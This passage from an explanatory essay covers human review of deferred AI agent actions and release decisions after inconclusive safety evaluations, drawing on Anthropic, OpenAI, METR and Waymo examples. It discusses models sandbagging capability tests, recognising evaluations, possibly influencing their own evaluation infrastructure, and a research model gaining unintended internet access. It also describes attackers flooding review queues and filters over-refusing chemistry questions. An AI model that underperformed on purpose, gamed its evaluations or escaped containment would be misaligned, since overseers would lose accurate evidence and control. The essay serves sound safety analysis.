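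Estimating a reviewer's accuracy from ordinary cases can also be misleading. Individual volunteers who had labelled a broader set of these photographs were right about 96% of the time, but a company that assumed the same accuracy on the deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated it. The 96% isn't directly comparable with the experiment's figures, because the experiment had different participants and the researchers chose photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

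Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other tasks, and a later experiment supports that doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 doctors and other clinicians to treat written cases based on real patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI scored all three conditions. For one group, the system hid the AI's wrong scores, along with a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

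These are the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong or the system hid its score:

| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments they missed | Unneeded treatments they gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the AI's incorrect scores stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed ones than when no AI was involved. Clinicians in the deferral group may have read a deferral as an opinion about the patient, even though they had all confirmed before starting that it was not. A clinician who sees "likely" beside pneumonia and no score beside heart failure could easily conclude that heart failure is less of a concern.

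The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Bondi and colleagues compared people who did and didn't know about a deferral on a single question, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared partial AI advice with none. The clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the extra misses. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that experience or training could help. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

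The missed treatments are the worrying result for agent oversight, because they correspond to unsafe actions that a reviewer lets through. A screen that shows green ticks for five checks and a blank for the sixth could also lead reviewers to miss such actions. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' miss rate with the screen and wording they will use.

### Hours, queues and tiredness

If a system defers 1,000 cases a day and each takes three minutes to review, the company needs 50 hours of review a day. At six hours of careful work per person, that takes nine people. If the company has only two reviewers, each case gets about 43 seconds, and the reviewers will probably start approving cases by habit.

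Sending fewer cases to human reviewers saves them a lot of time. In the running example, a person who reviewed only the 160 actions between the two thresholds would need 8 hours instead of 50. Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferring only 1% of photographs to people would reduce a month's work from about 302 hours to 3.

Having enough hours on average still isn't sufficient, because cases arrive unevenly. For one reviewer with random arrivals and, in the standard model, exponentially varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is

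$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times s$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy and $s$ is the average length of a review. With three-minute reviews, the wait is 12 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes at 95%. If cases arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue keeps growing until something changes. A company that staffs its review desk efficiently will therefore have long delays, and a company that wants quick answers has to pay for idle time.

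Each case also affects how well the person handles the next one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier methods treat a person's accuracy as constant. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the usual number is 50. The paper's system considers how many cases it has already sent to the person when deciding whether to send another. It might defer a hard case in the morning but decide an equally hard one itself in the evening.

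In the simulations, this was more accurate than methods that ignore tiredness, for the same amount of human work. But the tiredness was simulated too. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as the person warms up and then falls towards 50%. Nobody measured those numbers on real reviewers, so the study supports the idea of rationing attention but doesn't show when a company's own reviewers should stop.

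Harmless prompts take up a reviewer's time. If the reviewer's catch rate really does fall from 17% to 5% after 50 prompts, they also make the reviewer less likely to notice a dangerous one.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some taxis standing at junctions.

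Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some traffic signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. A car that has asked for confirmation waits for a reply, so the delays added to traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic as well as at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that some stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the surge also delayed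 answers on the hotline that firefighters and police use to reach Waymo.

The cars did roughly what their designers intended. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. The system relied on human assistants being available, and that assumption failed. Waymo's assistants could respond quickly when a few cars requested help for unrelated reasons, but the power cut caused many cars to request help at once.

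A surge in requests for help can quickly overwhelm a human team. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 160 requests an hour, which keeps between one and two people busy. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, there are 4,800 requests an hour, enough to occupy 40 people. A company is unlikely to keep 38 extra people on duty in case this happens.

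Stopping to wait is also a much worse default for many cars than for one. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. The post suggests that this is difficult when assistants handle each car separately.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so each car has the information it lacked and sends fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. These look like the right fixes, because one person can establish that the power is out and share that answer with every car, whereas hiring more assistants would only mean that people answer the same question hundreds of times.

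### If nobody answers

Deferral postpones a decision, so it always needs another fallback for cases the reviewer doesn't answer in time. Suppose a share $s$ of deferred cases go unanswered, and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of the unsafe cases they do see. The share of deferred unsafe actions that run is $s + (1-s)m$ if the system allows unanswered actions, and $(1-s)m$ if it holds them. With 30% unanswered and a 10% miss rate, those shares are 37% and 7%.

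Allowing an action after a timeout is especially risky when an attacker wants it to run, because they could flood the review queue with ambiguous but harmless requests and wait for the dangerous one to time out. If the system holds actions until a reviewer answers, the flood causes delays but lets nothing through, unless hurried reviewers start approving requests without checking them properly. When waiting is dangerous, as with a car in a junction, the system needs a tested manoeuvre it can carry out without a reply.

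The review must also be able to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action can still run, from an effective gate, which makes a rejection change what can happen next. The company can test this with two harmless actions, rejecting one and leaving the other unanswered, then checking that neither runs.

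Records should distinguish a reviewer's silence from a decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for work shared between people and agents, in which "I should not decide this" is a different event from a timeout, a failure or no reply. The difference affects what the system should do next, because a reviewer who declines may know a better person to ask, whereas a timeout may only mean that the reviewer is away.

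### Designing the handoff

The simplest improvement is to defer less often. The system can look up missing facts first, block the most suspicious actions outright where blocking is safe, and group cases that depend on the same question. This leaves the reviewer more time for the remaining cases. But the system can also defer too rarely. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which argues that people who are rarely involved lose the skill and attention they need when the automation fails.

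A company can test how often a reviewer misses dangerous actions by planting imitation ones, much as Anthropic's vendor did. If the reviewer catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate on such cases is below about 10%. The planted cases should resemble real deferred ones, because a reviewer who catches obvious attacks may still miss danger in ambiguous requests.

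The system also has to send the case to someone who can answer that question better than it can. The customer knows whether she agreed to a refund, and a database engineer knows whether a deletion will break the billing system. If each answered the other's question, the review would add delay but very little safety. When the missing fact is the person's own consent, the system can record the answer and run the verifier again.

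The request should then state which condition isn't met, which directs the reviewer's attention without suggesting an answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want each pause to follow from a specific requirement of the action rather than from a general feeling of low confidence. For example, "This refund exceeds the agent's limit, and no manager has approved it" shows a reviewer where to look, unlike "The AI is unsure. Approve?" The results from Bondi and colleagues suggest leaving out the machine's guess, at least until the reviewer has formed a view.

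Shahid and colleagues illustrate a fuller handoff with an agent that drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a credit above its limit. A reviewer changes the amount and records the reason. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer joins the decision. The log keeps the draft, the evidence, the edit and the reason. If reviewers keep making the same correction, the company can turn it into a rule and stop deferring those cases. The protocol supports this kind of handoff, but they offer no evidence yet that it improves reviewers' decisions.

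Finally, reviewers need time to think, so the action has to be able to wait safely. A company can arrange this by starting with a small volume of low-risk work and reviewing all of it. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams, only from a short list, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

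The physician initially sees every case, not only the difficult ones, so this isn't learning to defer. But the stages limit how much the clinic relies on the AI before anyone has evidence about it. If the physician found no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate would probably be below 3% (with 95% confidence). If there were still none after 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%. These figures assume the physician notices every bad prescription. If the physician noticed only half, the limits would be about twice as high. Approving 100 routine prescriptions in a row could also encourage the same habits as permission prompts.

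After the first 100 patients, the review can catch a bad prescription only after the patient gets it, though it can still help prevent the next one. That seems reasonable for acne creams, which a patient can usually stop using without lasting harm, but it would be a poor arrangement for an action that nobody can undo. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without carrying evidence over between classes. By that standard, 500 good prescriptions for acne wouldn't justify letting the same system prescribe blood thinners.

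## Release decisions when a safety evaluation is inconclusive

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could do something catastrophic, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. These tests can also be inconclusive. Developers then have to use the fallback to decide whether to release the whole model, a decision that may affect millions of users.

### Rule-out tests

A rule-out test is a task that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, so a model that fails it probably lacks the ability. Passing is only weak evidence that a model has the ability, because the task is easier than the dangerous activity itself.

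Some tests also have a second threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes virology tasks on which a score below 50% rules out the need for stricter protections and a score above 80% indicates that the model needs them. A score in between means more evaluation is needed. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on an influenza task and 90% on a coronavirus task.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. This table shows how the result of a rule-out test should change that estimate:

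| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 99% | 5% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Working, but dangerous models sometimes fail on purpose | 70% | 5% | 3.4% | 61% |

A test is saturated when nearly every current model passes it. A pass then barely changes the developer's estimate, leaving it at 10.4%. The test is now almost always inconclusive, though it hasn't become misleading.

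Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were inconclusive for Opus 4.6. The relevant threshold, AI R&D-4, was whether a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. One task was to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental software around it and 190-fold with the standard setup. On a broader set of research tasks, Anthropic would have ruled the ability out if the model had scored below 0.6, and it scored just above that, at 0.612.

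The model still fell short on a few tasks. For example, it passed 66% of the complex tests for a new compiler, below the 90% threshold. But Anthropic concluded that the automated tests as a group no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out AI R&D-4, and said it would probably discontinue them.

Harder tests would help, but they are slow to build when the relevant tasks take people weeks to complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

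### Models that suspect a test

The last row of the table shows a different problem, which researchers call sandbagging: a dangerous model fails the test on purpose. If it does this 30% of the time, a failed test leaves a 3.4% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 0.1%. Saturation prevents the test from giving a verdict, whereas sandbagging produces a wrong "not capable" verdict, which doesn't trigger a fallback.

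A model can only do this selectively if it can tell when someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it is able to do. But a model can consider that possibility without believing it, and a suspicious model may behave exactly as it would otherwise.

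Still, suspicion on this scale greatly weakens a good result. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test, and the runs resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior rises to about 7%. The evaluation is then inconclusive even though every run went well.

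Developers can look for signs of sandbagging. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an older model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. This could miss a model that held back without writing anything about it. Anthropic has also tried running evaluations while inhibiting a model's internal representations of being tested. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but researchers have to find the right representations.

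The testing software is another weak point. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation. The company didn't consider this a significant risk for that model, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it.

### Precautionary activation

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without establishing whether it could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, stricter protections apply if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This rule applies the principle of failing closed to a whole model, so Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3).

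The standard had two parts:

- Deployment measures had to make it hard to extract extended help with such weapons. Classifiers screened inputs and outputs in real time, and Anthropic added further monitoring, rewards for people who reported ways round the classifiers, and a process for fixing them quickly.
- Security measures had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from sophisticated attackers other than states. Anthropic used more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

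One of the security controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 100 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

Anthropic deliberately kept the measures narrow. It didn't intend them to stop someone from getting a single widely available fact, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. It also said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

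OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a browser and a command line. It treated the model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which its policy defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The classification activated extra safeguards, which Fortune (2025) reports included refusing prompts that might be meant to help make a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. OpenAI later classified GPT-5's reasoning model the same way and explained the decision in almost the same words.

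NTI, a group that works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. A more critical post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put the matching security controls in place. Outsiders can test a model's refusals themselves, but they can't see how well a company guards its weights.

In both cases the company released the model, so the default is more like switching to a safe baseline than blocking. The company also stops claiming that the model can't help make a weapon and claims only that the safeguards will stop people from getting that help. This new claim is statistical and depends on the safeguards working all the time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that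 it hadn't noticed earlier. A precaution that has lapsed unnoticed is worse than one a company never took, because people rely on it.

A company also has to build the safeguards before it needs them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began working on the standard for future models, at a time when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require it. Without that preparation, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it with weaker protections.

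Precautionary activation also leaves the same problem at the next level. Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3, it had to decide whether a model needed the still stricter protections above it. By Opus 4.6, the company said that ruling this out for weapons was "less clear" than it would like. For the first time, a model had passed the lower thresholds on all six of the company's short computational biology tasks. Anthropic relied instead on evidence such as a trial in which experts using the model still made an average of 6.6 critical errors in their plans for reconstructing a virus.

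### A staff survey in place of a test

Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so the company based its decision about AI R&D-4 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6, with better software and tools around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

| First answer | Staff |
| --- | --- |
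| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic contacted the five respondents who hadn't answered "unlikely". Anthropic says some of them had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and others became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported in the system card that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

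The company asked people because, it argued, measuring AI's effect on real research could be more efficient, and eventually more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks. Staff could also describe weaknesses that short tests miss. They said the model struggled to manage a week-long task with ordinary ambiguity, to revise its plans when it learned something new, and to find simple solutions. Usage data also showed that the model had failed many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

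METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey in detail. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, objected mainly to the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The options were far too coarse for this decision, because if extra protections are justified at a 2% chance of danger, learning that the chance is below 50% doesn't help determine whether to add them.

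METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, based on its experience of running trials with software developers. It considered the other problems less serious:

- The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards low answers.
- Only people whose answers implied more risk got a follow-up. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
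- Sixteen is a small sample.

The follow-up matters more than METR's rating suggests. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, but nobody checked. Rechecking only the alarming answers can make the result more reassuring but never less. Claude Code's second review has a similar limitation because it covers only what the fast filter flagged.

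One of the five also never directly said that the model was below the threshold, so METR objected to the statement that none of the 16 believed the model met it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement in its risk report. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had said the model was below the threshold, up to 17% of its technical staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

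METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It hadn't found such an ability in its own tests, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The record of public use didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide, so part of the evidence that justifies the release came from releasing the model. That is tolerable if early mistakes are small and reversible, but a developer can't rely on evidence gathered after release if a mistake could be catastrophic.

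The survey's verdict also had less effect than it seems. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case for how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic wrote that case anyway, in a Sabotage Risk Report, because it had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 so that compliance wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and found the evidence generally clear. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but the process was breaking down. That seems a fair reading, since the precautionary report supported the decision better than the survey did.

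Later assessments relied on other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 relies on the finding that the model is no more capable than the company's most capable one. This is reasonable, but any mistake in the earlier model's assessment carries over to the new one. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic included the trend in an internal capabilities index. Anthropic still used staff surveys, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises a later one for omitting basic details, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

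### Deciding on expected progress

METR had also objected that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for the speed-up itself. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

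In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

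METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

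The threshold of two lies well inside that range, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Readers can't fully check METR's judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. This is a limited form of verdict provenance, because readers know who judged and roughly why, but not what the evidence was.

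Early in November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

This is a sensible way to write a threshold because either an observation or an expectation is enough to meet it, so a company can't escape it by saying its measurements are inconclusive. It works like a cascade in which every check must approve. The weakness is that the company makes the forecast itself, and another company with the same data could expect less. On November 6, Cotra, who had seen only the published part of METR's report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company was still saying only that it might soon.

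### Stopping

A developer can also stop work until it knows more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was a containment failure rather than an inconclusive test score, but it left a similar gap in the company's safety argument, because one of the assumptions had turned out to be false.

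A company has reason to pause evaluation as well as training, because a test involves running the model, and if the containment is faulty, the test can cause the harm it was meant to predict. But tests are how the company learns whether a model is dangerous, so during the pause it learns nothing new about the model and has to use the time to fix the containment.

OpenAI changed several things before or after it resumed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that doesn't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order.

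The company also now requires a safety case (a written argument backed by evidence) and a review each time a model moves from research to use by staff, and from there to release. If an evaluation is inconclusive, a useful default is therefore to keep the model at its current stage. The stage at which it has to stop depends on the danger. Withholding a model from the public is a good response to the risk that customers will misuse it for weapons, but it doesn't reduce the risk that AI will speed up AI research, because that happens inside the company, with models it may never release.

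A pause is the closest equivalent to holding an action and the only one of these defaults that doesn't rely on safeguards around a running model. But it is expensive, and competitors can keep working, so it needs a stated condition for restarting, such as passing a containment test that the old system would have failed. Otherwise the company is likely to end the pause when the expense becomes uncomfortable, regardless of what it has learned.

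### Precaution and judgment

The main argument for precaution is that it leaves the burden of proof where the safety policy put it. If the policy requires a developer to show that a model is below a threshold, and the developer can't, the protections apply. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, which would be very hard to do before any harm occurred.

Precautions also burden people who have done nothing wrong. An earlier version of Anthropic's misuse filter wrongly flagged 26% of expert-level chemistry questions. If every later model gets the same precaution, chemists will face these errors indefinitely, even if none of the models was ever dangerous.

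Precaution also depends on the threshold that triggers it, and companies set their own. In the virus trial, Anthropic had said that fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would be an important sign of growing ability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the figure to 1.8, saying that this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors, but a later model whose users averaged three would no longer raise concern. Anthropic may well be right about the obstacles, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new threshold is more accurate or just more convenient for the company, especially when it is introduced as models approach the old one.

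Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed one. If he is right, companies already decide the difficult cases by judgment and follow the written rules only when the rules agree with that judgment.

Judgment worked well for Opus 4.6. Someone relying on the saturated tests could have concluded that the model was close to replacing a researcher, while staff who used it every day saw why it wasn't, and later evidence supported them. But an outsider had no good way to know this at the time. The people answering worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and nobody could rerun the survey as they could a test. METR found the survey's flaws only because Anthropic shared the questions privately. Better surveys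 would help, and METR's suggestions are easy to adopt: letting people give any percentage, surveying more people and using neutral wording.

A company can also limit the role of judgment, as with a weak check in a cascade, by letting staff and outside experts add protections but not remove them. Under that rule, five answers expressing concern out of 16 would have been enough to treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed AI R&D-4. This would have added little burden, because Anthropic had already met the requirements. To lift a protection, the company would need a test that can still rule the danger out. Where no such test exists, the protection would stay. That is easy to accept for the security of the weights, which barely affects users, and harder for filters that block legitimate biology.
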